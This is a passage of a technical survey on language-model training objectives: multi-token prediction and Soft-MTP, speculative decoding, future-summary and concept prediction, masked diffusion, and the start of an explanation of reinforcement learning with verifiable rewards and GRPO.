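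### Separating the useful signal from the noise

The most detailed account of why multi-token prediction helps some models and hurts others comes from Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*. It starts from the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model. Let $p$ be an extra head's prediction for some token, $x$ the token that actually appeared (a 1 for that token and 0 for all others), and $W$ the shared output matrix. Let $q$ be the main model's own prediction for the same token, made later, once it has read everything before it. Adding and subtracting $q$ splits the gradient at the head's internal state in two:

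$$W^{\top}(p - x) = \underbrace{W^{\top}(p - q)}_{\text{self-distillation}} + \underbrace{W^{\top}(q - x)}_{\text{residual}}$$

The first part moves the head's prediction for a future token toward the one the main model will make when it reaches that token. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model is its own teacher. The second part is the main model's error on that token.

Take a text that is about to say "New York", and three candidates for the second word:

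| | York | Jersey | Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's prediction $p$ | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Main model after "New", $q$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Self-distillation, $p - q$ | −0.35 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| Residual if the text has "York" | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Residual if the text has "Jersey" | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |

Training moves in the opposite direction from these numbers, so the self-distillation part lowers "Angeles" and raises the other two, whichever word the text contains. The residual reverses direction depending on the word. If "York" really follows "New" 80 percent of the time, the residuals average out to zero and add only noise. As the main model improves, the residual carries less information but remains noisy.

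Teoh measured both parts in models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The models were trained on about 31.5 billion tokens of web text, with three sequential modules and a weight of 1. The residual made up about 80 percent of the added gradient that reached the trunk. Its signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average gradient with its variation between batches, was 4.1 times lower than self-distillation's in the smallest model and 4.6 times lower in the largest. When Teoh moved the trunk's state a small step along each part, the self-distillation step lowered the next-token loss and the residual step raised it.

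The remedy, Soft-MTP, removes the residual from the updates to the trunk and the modules. Computing the self-distillation part directly would require storing two full sets of vocabulary probabilities. Soft-MTP avoids this by adding each module's state to the main model's state and subtracting it again, with gradients blocked on the added copy. The two cancel, so the predictions don't change. But during the backward pass, the next-token loss gives the module a gradient equal to minus the residual, which cancels the residual in the module's own loss. Soft-MTP requires changing one line of code and added no measurable overhead.

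At 1.2 billion parameters, with the bottom four rows measured after further training on mathematics or code, the results were:

| | Next token | Standard multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |
| GSM8K | 47.69 | 48.60 | 49.66 |
| MATH-500 | 24.80 | 23.20 | 25.00 |
| HumanEval, 64 attempts | 39.02 | 40.85 | 43.90 |
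| MBPP, 64 attempts | 58.80 | 59.80 | 61.00 |

Soft-MTP averaged higher on benchmarks than standard multi-token prediction at all four model sizes, but it beat plain next-token training only at 689 million parameters and above. On web text similar to the training data, plain next-token training had the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) at every size, although the gap to Soft-MTP narrowed from 4.7 percent to 1.6 percent as the models grew.

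The evidence against standard multi-token prediction is stronger than the evidence that Soft-MTP improves on next-token training. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, but the three modules added 26 percent to the computation per token, and Teoh did not train a next-token model for longer to match. A weight of 1 on three modules is also much heavier than DeepSeek's settings, so standard multi-token prediction may do less harm in a typical large model. In shorter runs at 332 million parameters, Soft-MTP still outperformed the standard version at a weight of 0.25.

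### Whether the gain comes from planning ahead

DeepSeek's report suggests that the module could help by giving the model more training signal per token and by leading it to prepare its internal states for later tokens. Teoh's results count against the first explanation, because the larger models did better without the residual, which is the only part of the added gradient that depends on the word being predicted. The rest of the gradient gives the trunk no information about the text beyond what next-token training already provides, but it does require the state at each position to hold what the model will need for its next few predictions.

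This preparation covers a phrase at most, because the model predicts only one to three extra tokens. No result here shows that a model trained this way plans a paragraph or a proof. Gloeckle and colleagues found other benefits that don't require planning. Very small models trained to predict two tokens were much better at completing a name that had appeared earlier in a story, but this advantage disappeared at around 100 million parameters. On a synthetic arithmetic task, predicting several tokens improved generalization more than tripling the model's size did.

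Teoh's analysis is still compatible with real planning on tasks such as path-star, where the earlier tokens determine the later ones. On these tasks, the main model's later prediction almost exactly matches the true token, so the residual nearly vanishes and the two versions of the method coincide. In ordinary prose, most words are uncertain even with full context, and the residual dominates.

### Faster generation

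A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. Speculative decoding reduces the number of runs. A predictor that needs little compute drafts several tokens, and the main model checks the draft in a single run, since a Transformer can process known tokens in parallel. The main model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. Extra heads are convenient for drafting because they are already attached to the model. If parallel heads draft "New Angeles", the main model keeps "New" and replaces "Angeles".

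With greedy decoding, the model accepts a drafted token only if it would have picked the same one. With random sampling, it accepts a token with probability $\min(1, q/p)$, where $p$ is the drafter's probability for that token and $q$ is the model's. Suppose the drafter gives "York" 0.6 and "Jersey" 0.4, while the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The model always accepts a drafted "York" and accepts a drafted "Jersey" a quarter of the time, so it accepts 70 percent of drafted tokens. Whenever it rejects "Jersey", it outputs "York" instead, which brings the share of "York" to exactly 0.9. Drafting therefore speeds up generation without changing the distribution of the model's text.

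DeepSeek-V3 accepts its second predicted token 85 to 90 percent of the time and generates 1.8 times as many tokens per second. Gloeckle and colleagues measured speedups of 2.7 times on text and 3.0 times on code, where 2.5 of 3 drafted tokens were accepted on average. Drafting also takes time, so Teoh's 1.2-billion-parameter model produced about 2.7 tokens per run on web text but was only 1.74 times faster. Soft-MTP, which trains its modules to match the predictions used to check their drafts, improved speed by about 1.5 percent.

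How well a model drafts tokens is a poor guide to its ability. In the token order experiments at 7 billion parameters, the sequential modules drafted best, with about 3.0 accepted tokens per run on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.4 for parallel heads and 1.5 for token order prediction. However, the token order prediction model had the best benchmark results overall.

### How open models used the heads in 2026

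Several developers have used extra prediction heads both to improve the model and to speed up generation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with one extra head, whose loss has a weight of 0.1. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model and 105 billion tokens, adding the head increased training time by 7 percent and brought what the report calls significant benchmark gains, with almost no change in validation loss. The developers remove the head for evaluation but offer it as a drafter for faster generation. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA model, also cites both benefits.

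*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes using multi-token prediction for the two purposes at different stages of training. During pretraining, the model had one prediction module, whose loss weight fell from 0.3 to 0.1. The developers report gains across benchmarks, with the largest on reasoning. Later in training, they expanded to three modules to draft longer stretches of text.

A module that predicts one token well often does poorly when drafting several. *AngelSpec* (2026) attributes this to a mismatch like exposure bias: training applies the module once, to true tokens, while drafting applies it repeatedly to its own output. *AngelSpec* therefore runs the module on its own predictions during training. Nemotron 3 Super instead trains a single shared head to predict tokens at several distances ahead, and it averages 3.45 accepted tokens per check when drafting seven.

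Other work aims only to make generation faster. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes "MTP boosting", which trains the head against the finished model. For the Super model, this and an earlier round of head training raised the average accepted length from 4.29 to 4.72 on one measure and from 3.79 to 4.61 on another. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) uses the heads to speed up reinforcement learning, where generating responses often takes most of the time. It also found that, under one acceptance rule, the choice of training loss for the heads changed acceptance by less than 0.3 percent.

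According to Teoh, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also train with multi-token prediction, but DeepSeek has since dropped it from one model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists DSpark among the model's components, and Teoh describes DSpark as a drafter trained after pretraining. If a separate drafter is just as fast, the only reason left for multi-token pretraining is to improve the model's ability. It is not yet known how well such drafters work on a model that never trained to predict more than one token ahead.

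### Settings and signs of harm

To improve a model's ability, predicting one extra token is the safest start, since DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2 and Mellum2 were all pretrained that way. In 2024, predicting four tokens at once worked best on two of three code tests but did worse on ordinary language. More prediction heads mainly help with drafting tokens, and a developer can add them late, as MiniMax did. For models below roughly a billion parameters, plain next-token training is the better default.

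**Weight and schedule.** The weight on the extra heads' loss commonly starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.1, though none of the reports shows that this is the best choice. Lowering the weight gives the next-token loss more influence on training relative to the extra heads. For fine-tuning, the next-token loss alone may be enough. When Gloeckle and colleagues fine-tuned on competition programming problems, the best results came from a model pretrained to predict four tokens at once and fine-tuned to predict only the next one.

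**Keeping the heads.** Discarding the extra prediction heads leaves an ordinary model that runs at ordinary speed, so keeping them makes sense if generation speed matters. Post-training changes the main model's predictions, however, and the heads then need retraining to match. MiniMax found that the heads turned out worse when the main model stayed frozen throughout their training than when everything was trained together. Joint training can change the model's abilities, so the model needs to be evaluated again afterward.

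To detect harm, a developer needs a baseline trained with the same computing budget but no extra heads. A higher next-token loss on held-out text is the most direct warning, but checking loss alone isn't enough, because Mellum2's benchmarks improved while its loss hardly changed. Results on knowledge and multiple-choice tests are worth checking separately, since gains on code can offset declines there in an average.

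Teoh also tracked the effective rank of the output matrix, roughly the number of independent directions available for telling tokens apart. It was 496 with next-token training, 131 with standard multi-token prediction and 437 with Soft-MTP. The model trained with standard multi-token prediction still matched the next-token model's benchmark average, so a falling rank doesn't prove damage, though it is a reason to run more tests.

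## Predicting summaries, concepts or masked text

The extra heads in multi-token prediction predict only a few tokens ahead, and each additional token requires another prediction. The most helpful information can come much later in the text. For example, the last line of a proof may determine which lemma the first line should introduce. Researchers have therefore tried targets that cover more text at once: a summary of what comes later, a vector or code for a longer span, or hidden words that the model fills in using the text on both sides.

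### Summaries of the text ahead

*Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal et al., 2026) proposes future summary prediction. It keeps the next-token loss and adds one auxiliary head that predicts a summary of the text starting two tokens ahead. This head is used only during training, and the finished model generates text in the usual way.

The simpler kind of summary is a bag of words, which records which tokens occur in a window of future text but not where. Take the line `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]` again. Just after `return`, the next-token loss covers `sorted`, while the bag contains `set`, `xs`, `2` and the punctuation. Let $a_i$ be 1 if vocabulary token $i$ occurs in the window and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the head's probability that it occurs. The added loss is

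$$L_{\text{bag}} = -\sum_{i} w_i\left[a_i\log p_i + (1-a_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

A probability of 0.3 for `set`, which does occur, adds 1.20 to the loss before weighting. The same probability for `max`, which doesn't occur, adds 0.36. The weights $w_i$ can make distinctive tokens count for more than common ones.

The other kind of summary comes from a second language model that reads from right to left. The researchers train this reverse model to predict each token from everything after it. Its internal state $r(x_{\ge t+2})$ therefore contains whatever in the later text helps to determine $x_{t+1}$. The auxiliary head's output $A_\phi(x_{\le t})$ has to match that state:

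$$L_{\text{rev}} = \left\lVert A_\phi(x_{\le t}) - r(x_{\ge t+2})\right\rVert_2^2$$

The idea has a forerunner in Twin Networks, a 2017 method that matched the states of a forward and a backward recurrent network.

Mahajan and colleagues tested the bag of words on path-star graphs with two paths, where guessing gives 50 percent. These are the percentages of correct paths:

| Training | Paths of 6 nodes | Paths of 8 nodes |
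|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 45 | 45 |
| One extra head | 66 | 48 |
| Four extra heads | 97 | 48 |
| Bag of all later nodes | 100 | 100 |

Predicting the bag requires lookup chains of many lengths, which lets the model learn the short ones first. This fits Frydenlund's finding that easier subtasks make the problem learnable.

A bag of words treats all later tokens alike, which is a drawback when most of them are irrelevant. The researchers showed this with a version of the sibling task in which each text joins 2 to 10 unrelated families, each listed as three children followed by their parent. Every method eventually learned the task, so they compared training time. The bag of words sped up learning only with six or fewer families, while the reverse model's state helped at every number. Some of the reverse model's attention heads, which select the earlier inputs to use, attended only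 to tokens from the same family, so its state probably left out most of the unrelated ones.

### Results at 3 and 8 billion parameters

The larger experiment trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and science. The multi-token models had a single extra head, to match the single head of the new method. Scores are in percent:

| Benchmark | Next token | Parallel head | Sequential module | Bag of 12 | Bag of 100 | Reverse model |
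|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 45.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 54.1 |

The reverse model's summaries beat next-token training on five of the six benchmarks, all but GSM8K, where no method did. The gain on MATH is smaller than the standard error, and on HumanEval+ a single parallel head did equally well. The lead is clearest on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but scores on ARC-Easy vary by 15 points between methods, so a 5-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks.

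For mathematics and code, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right, and each method uses the sampling temperature that works best for it. The researchers averaged over three random seeds, but the standard error of the loss on held-out text is 0.0000. The seeds therefore seem to have varied only the evaluation, and a second training run might rank the methods differently.

The 3-billion-parameter models, trained on 250 billion tokens, are a partial check:

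| Benchmark | Next token | Parallel head | Sequential module | Reverse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 26.3 | 27.2 | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.3 | 24.5 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| GSM8K | 41.0 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| MATH | 21.3 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 21.2 |
| MBPP | 52.1 | 52.6 | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 30.1 | 32.1 | 34.8 | 30.5 |

The ARC scores here are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Compared with next-token training, the reverse model's summaries clearly helped only on GSM8K, the one benchmark where they lost at 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek's sequential module did better on both code tests. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that their method benefits more from scale, which is possible, but two model sizes with different winners on each benchmark don't establish a trend.

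A bigger objection is that the reverse model roughly doubled the computation, since it was as large as the main model and trained on the same data for as many steps. A developer could have used the same total computation to train a next-token model for twice as long, but the researchers did not run that comparison. They argue that text is now scarcer than computing power and that developers can reuse one reverse model to train several later models. Both arguments are reasonable for a large laboratory, but neither shows that the method is the best use of the extra computation. The bag of words needs no second model, but at 8 billion parameters it beat next-token training consistently only on code, and by smaller margins.

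Heads that predicted a random token from a window of future tokens did worse than a head that predicted the token two places ahead, and longer windows made the results worse. With a window of 32, the GSM8K score fell from 67.8 percent to 59.8 percent.

### Concepts that guide the next tokens

Some methods train the model to predict a summary of future text, but use the summary only during training. In concept prediction, the model predicts a vector or code for a longer span of text and also uses that prediction when it generates text.

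"Concept" has no fixed meaning in this research. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) uses "next concept prediction" to mean training that also accepts a noun's synonyms and broader terms, such as "fruit" for "berry". This reduces the penalty for choosing a related word, but the model still predicts one word at a time.

Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta brought wide attention to prediction above the level of words with *Large Concept Models* (2024). They trained a model to predict a vector for the next sentence, in an embedding space shared by many languages. They report that it generalized better than existing models of its size to languages it wasn't specifically trained on. The model works only with sentence vectors, so a separate decoder has to turn them back into words, and any detail missing from a vector is lost.

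Later designs keep the ordinary tokens. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2026) takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained beforehand to break a model's internal states into separate features. The language model predicts these features and mixes them into its own states. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), by Liu, Song and colleagues, instead builds a vocabulary of concepts from the model's own states. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (September 2026), by the Intern-NCP Team from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes a much larger version.

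NCP-ArchPreview has 8.9 billion parameters in three parts. A 16-layer encoder turns tokens into internal states $h_t$. The model averages these in groups of four, and each average is a concept:

$$c_m = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} h_{4(m-1)+i}$$

An 8-layer concept module reads the concepts so far and predicts the next one. A 16-layer decoder then predicts ordinary tokens. For example, once the model has read tokens 1 to 4, the concept module predicts a vector for tokens 5 to 8, and the model adds that vector to the states from which the decoder predicts each of those four tokens. The decoder therefore produces text one token at a time, and the model doesn't need to convert concepts back into words.

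The concept module can't output just any vector. The model divides each 4,096-number concept into 32 segments, and each segment has a codebook of 128 learned entries. The module gives a probability to every entry and outputs their weighted average. With 32 segments, the entries allow $128^{32}$ combinations, or about $10^{67}$, from only 4,096 stored vectors. The loss compares the predicted concept $\hat c_m$ with the real one:

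$$L_{\text{NCP}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=2}^{M}\left\lVert \hat c_m - \operatorname{sg}(c_m)\right\rVert_2^2$$

where $M$ is the number of concepts and $\operatorname{sg}$, for stop-gradient, tells training to treat the target as a constant. The total loss also includes the next-token loss and a term that moves codebook entries toward the concepts they represent.

The team trained the model on 5.73 trillion tokens and compared it with the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on the same data. After a second stage on more carefully selected text, it compared them again. These are average scores by type of test, in percent:

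| | Olmo 3, stage 1 | NCP, stage 1 | Olmo 3, stage 2 | NCP, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.5 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics | 20.8 | 24.5 | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Code | 25.2 | 27.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 84.5 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| All tests | 46.6 | 49.0 | 57.0 | 57.6 |

The overall lead shrank from 2.45 points to 0.59, and the lead on code became a deficit. The team suggests that fitting the whole mixture better may have weakened the model on code, which made up only about a tenth of the second stage. In three variants of that stage, a lower final loss also came with worse benchmark results.

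NCP-ArchPreview reached Olmo 3's final stage 1 loss after 51.3 percent of the tokens. That figure overstates the effect of the concept objective, because the new model also has eight more layers, extra connections between layers, and a different optimizer from the released baseline. In controlled runs over the first 200 billion tokens, a standard model with the same amount of computation had a clearly higher loss than NCP-ArchPreview. A standard model with the same number of parameters did about as well or slightly better, but used 18 percent more computation. Adding the concept module, the extra connections and the concept loss one at a time lowered the loss at each step. The efficiency gain is therefore credible, but much of it comes from the architecture.

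Each of these concepts covers four tokens, no more than some multi-token heads predict, and the tokens are grouped without regard to phrase boundaries. The results don't show that the model plans over sentences.

### Writing from coarse codes to fine ones

*Next-Concept Modeling* (Kumbong, Khare and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system that represents an entire text as codes and predicts those codes instead of tokens. The system works from coarse to fine, much as one can approximate 7.36 by starting with 7, adding 0.4 and then subtracting 0.04.

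An encoder first turns a text of $L$ tokens into $L$ vectors. The first level compresses them into a handful, replaces each with the closest entry in a codebook, and stretches the result back to full length. The next level uses more codes to describe what the first one missed, and the process continues until the last level has one code per token. A decoder then converts the sum of all levels into words. Once this system works, the researchers freeze it and train a Transformer to predict the codes:

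$$p(r_1,\dots,r_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{i=1}^{\ell_k}p_\theta\left(r_k^i \mid \hat z^{(k-1)}\right)$$

Here $r_k^i$ is code $i$ of level $k$, $\ell_k$ is the number of codes at that level, and $\hat z^{(k-1)}$ is the text as described by the earlier levels. The model predicts all codes within a level at once, so it needs one run per level instead of one per token. Codes within a level can clash, like the two halves of "New Angeles", but later levels can correct them. To prepare the model for its own mistakes, the researchers randomly replace some earlier codes during training.

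Their models had roughly 100 million parameters or fewer, and they trained a separate one for each dataset. In this table, the number of model runs per output is in brackets, and ROUGE-L and BLEU measure overlap with a reference text. The summary and translation scores are without guidance, an optional technique that runs a model both with and without the source text to strengthen the source's influence:

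| Task | Left-to-right model | Best diffusion or flow model | Next-Concept Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ROUGE-L | 24.4 (64) | 26.6 (128) | 28.0 (8) |
| German to English, BLEU | 25.2 (64) | 24.8 (64) | 22.6 (11) |
| Hard Sudoku, percent solved | 1.0 (128) | 81.3 (16) | 86.1 (12) |

With guidance, the best diffusion or flow models scored higher than the table shows, reaching 28.6 on summaries in 184 runs and 26.4 on translation in 128. Next-Concept Modeling can also use extra runs, by generating several outputs and choosing the one most similar to the others. This raised its scores to 29.6 on summaries in 128 runs and 25.2 on translation in 132, so it beat the diffusion and flow models on summaries but not on translation. The reported speedups of 10 to 31 times are relative to diffusion models, not to left-to-right ones.

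Kumbong and colleagues suggest that deciding the overall structure first helps with global planning. Sudoku fits that idea because every cell constrains others across the board, but it is also unusually hard to solve from left to right. Diffusion models, which can also fill in the board in any order, got most of the same benefit.

Recovering the exact text is harder than recovering an image, because one wrong token can break a program. With every level in place, the decoder restored 100 percent of tokens for Sudoku and 99.99 percent for web text, but only 98.79 percent for translation, or about one error per 83 tokens. The models also make their own mistakes, such as renaming the footballer Gary Taylor-Fletcher "James" in one sample summary. The largest model in the study had 725 million parameters and was tested only on short news text, so the method's performance at the size of current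 chatbots is still unknown.

### When the target becomes trivial

Unlike a token, which is a fixed target, a vector produced by a network can change during training. The easiest way to predict the vector may be to make it uninformative, which researchers call collapse.

Suppose an encoder represents one text by the number 3 and another by 7, and a predictor that can't distinguish them always predicts 5. The squared error is 4 for each. If the encoder shrinks its outputs to 0.3 and 0.7, the predictor can predict 0.5, and the error falls to 0.04. The loss is a hundred times lower, although the predictor still can't distinguish the texts. If the encoder gives every text the same number, the predictor can always predict that number, and the loss falls to zero.

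The methods differ in how exposed they are:

- **Bag of words.** The target comes straight from the text, so it can't collapse. It can still be too easy in a different way, because almost every token in the vocabulary is absent from any given window. A head that always predicts absence is nearly always right, which is one reason to give distinctive words more weight.
- **Reverse model.** Its own next-token loss keeps its states informative. The forward model learns to match those states but doesn't get to change them. Concepts from an autoencoder trained beforehand have the same protection.
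- **NCP-ArchPreview.** This design is the most exposed, because the encoder that supplies the targets is still training. The stop-gradient removes the direct incentive to make targets easier. The encoder does receive the concept loss through the earlier concepts that serve as input, but the next-token loss punishes it for discarding useful information. Another stop-gradient makes the codebook follow the encoder's states, so the states don't drift toward the codebook.
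- **Next-Concept Modeling.** The codes have to reproduce the original text, which rules out a constant code. The coarse levels could still be empty, with the last one doing all the work. To prevent this, the researchers often drop the finer levels during training and require the decoder to reconstruct the text from what remains. On average across levels, the system used between 62 and 90 percent of its codebook entries, depending on the dataset.

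A low concept loss alone is not evidence of learning. If it drops quickly to almost nothing while next-token loss and benchmark scores stay the same, the targets may have collapsed. A developer can confirm this by measuring how much the target vectors vary between unrelated texts and how many codebook entries are in use.

### Masked diffusion

Masked diffusion models avoid this problem because they predict real tokens. Training hides some of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several passes.

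Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, give the standard loss for iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China and ByteDance. For each text, training draws a ratio $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$. If $\tilde x$ is the text with its gaps and $H$ is the set of hidden positions, then

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in H}-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid \tilde x)\right]$$

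Suppose $t$ is 0.4 and the model sees "These ___ are ___." If it gives "berries" a probability of 0.05 and "toxic" 0.40, their losses are 3.00 and 0.92. Dividing the total by 0.4 compensates for the visible words and gives 9.8, a loss on the scale of the whole sentence. BERT also restored hidden words, but it hid a fixed share of them. Here $t$ can be close to 1, so the model also learns to begin with almost no words visible.

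Each term in the loss is still minus the log-probability of one exact token, so it counts as a token loss even though the model uses context from the whole text. The chain rule works in any order, and masked training in effect averages over many orders instead of always going left to right. It therefore shares the limits of next-token training on truth and usefulness. The next-token loss equals minus the log-probability of the text, whereas the masked loss is, on average, an upper bound on it. A higher loss for a diffusion model may partly reflect a loose bound.

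To generate text, iLLaDA adds a block of hidden positions after the prompt and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, then runs again to predict the remaining positions using the words it kept. It fills one block after another until the text reaches an end marker. Filling in many positions in one pass is fast, but it risks mismatched combinations like "New Angeles". Kumbong and colleagues note that quality can drop sharply with fewer passes. Each pass also processes the full sequence, and the model can't directly reuse stored computation the way a left-to-right model does.

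Nie and colleagues trained iLLaDA on 12 trillion tokens and compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model from 2024 trained on 18 trillion. The table has scores in percent before and after instruction training, with gaps where the study did not report a test for both versions:

| Benchmark | iLLaDA base | Qwen2.5 base | iLLaDA instruct | Qwen2.5 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.8 | 71.9 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
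| MMLU-Pro | – | – | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | – | – | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| BBH | 71.3 | 63.9 | – | – |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 51.5 | – | – |
| HellaSwag | 76.6 | 79.0 | – | – |
| GSM8K | 81.9 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 38.4 | 41.1 | 56.7 | 75.5 |
| HumanEval | 50.0 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| MBPP | 57.8 | 63.6 | 58.0 | 79.2 |
| Average | 63.9 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 77.1 |

The iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 base models are about equal on average, with iLLaDA ahead on reasoning and knowledge and behind on code. After instruction training, Qwen2.5 leads by 10 points. Nie and colleagues attribute most of this gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA did not, but they haven't tested that explanation.

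The models differ in training data as well as method, and the researchers say the comparison is not fully matched. They also scored iLLaDA's multiple-choice answers with a rule that reveals each candidate answer in the order that is easiest for the model to predict. Compared with the usual likelihood bound, this rule added 2.3 points on HellaSwag and 0.6 on ARC-Challenge, too little to explain the lead on ARC-Challenge. The results show that a masked model can match a good left-to-right model of its size, but not that masked training is better for the same data and computation.

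Masked-text prediction may be most useful when data is scarce. Hiding different words each time lets a model learn more from the same text, and iLLaDA's results generally kept improving over 12 passes through its 25 billion tokens of instruction data. The need for repetition can also be a drawback, since some small diffusion models process more than 500 billion tokens in repeated passes over a single web dataset. Developers already offer diffusion models commercially, and Kumbong and colleagues name Mercury and DiffusionGemma as examples.

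### Choosing a target

The choice of target depends first on how far ahead the useful information lies. If it is within a phrase, one extra token is enough, and a summary of the next hundred adds mostly noise. If an early decision depends on something much later, as in a path-star graph, a few extra heads won't reach far enough, and a long summary may help. Extending the bag from 12 tokens to 100 raised GSM8K by 1.5 points but lowered ARC-Challenge by 10, so it's worth trying several lengths on a small model before a long run. However, the 3-billion-parameter results above suggest that the ranking may change with model size.

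Distance only helps if the model can predict something about what is there. For a target vector $a$ and a prediction $A$ based on the text so far, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert A-a\rVert^2 = \lVert A-\mathbb{E}[a]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert a-\mathbb{E}[a]\rVert^2$$

where the averages run over possible continuations of that text. Training can reduce the first part, while the second is uncertainty that no prediction removes. The best prediction is the average of the possible futures, which is useful if they have something in common and nearly meaningless if they don't. A developer can estimate this before pretraining by freezing an existing model and training a small head to predict the proposed target on new text. If the head does no better than one that ignores the text and always gives the overall average, the target is too far away or too noisy.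 If it is almost perfect from the start, the target has little to teach.

The choice of method also depends on the kind of output needed. Training a model to predict future summaries leaves an ordinary model that works with existing software, and a bag of words is the summary that takes the least computation to try. NCP-ArchPreview also writes ordinary tokens from left to right, but it needs its concept module every time it runs. Masked diffusion produces ordinary text in a different order, so it needs new methods for generation and reinforcement learning. Systems that write entirely in vectors or codes depend on a decoder to recover the text. They are a poor fit for source code, names and numbers unless that recovery is virtually exact, and any reasoning in vectors is hard for people to read. For most developers who already have a left-to-right model, the natural next experiment after multi-token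 prediction is to predict a bag of words or a reverse-model summary, provided that the next-token baseline gets the same total computation, including the computation used by the reverse model.

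## Scoring whole responses with an automatic checker

A model that predicts future summaries, concepts or masked words is still learning to match existing text. With an automatic checker, the model can write its own responses and learn from whether they pass. The checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or runs tests on code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is the main method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

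The model samples several responses to a problem, the checker scores each one, and an update makes the better ones more likely. The update is next-token training on the model's own responses, with each response weighted by its reward. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) describe this as guessing and checking in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. Ranzato and colleagues had applied the idea earlier to machine translation in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, which also described exposure bias. They rewarded each complete translation for its overlap with a reference translation, the same measure researchers used to judge the finished system.

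### From a score to an update

Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. That doesn't work directly on a pass/fail score, because the score depends on which tokens are sampled. In the second-largest-number problem, suppose the model writes `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which passes, with probability 0.25 and `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which fails, with probability 0.75. Raising the first probability to 0.26 usually leaves the sampled program and its score unchanged, and occasionally switches to the other program. The score never changes gradually, so it has no useful derivative.

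The average score over all possible responses does change gradually, because it depends on their probabilities. If $R(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to problem $x$, the average is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

The reward of a given response doesn't depend on the parameters, so only the probability needs differentiating. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

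The right-hand side, called the policy gradient, is an average over the model's own responses, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. By the chain rule, the update raises the probability of every token in a rewarded response.

In the example, suppose the parameter is the log-odds of writing `set`. A passing sample contributes 0.75 to the gradient and a failing one contributes nothing, so the average is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, the exact derivative. Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward leaves this average unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1 and raising some must lower others. With a baseline of 0.25, passing samples contribute 0.5625 and failing samples 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance falls by more than half. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

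### One update with GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same problem. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FIPO*, give the advantage of response $i$ as

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

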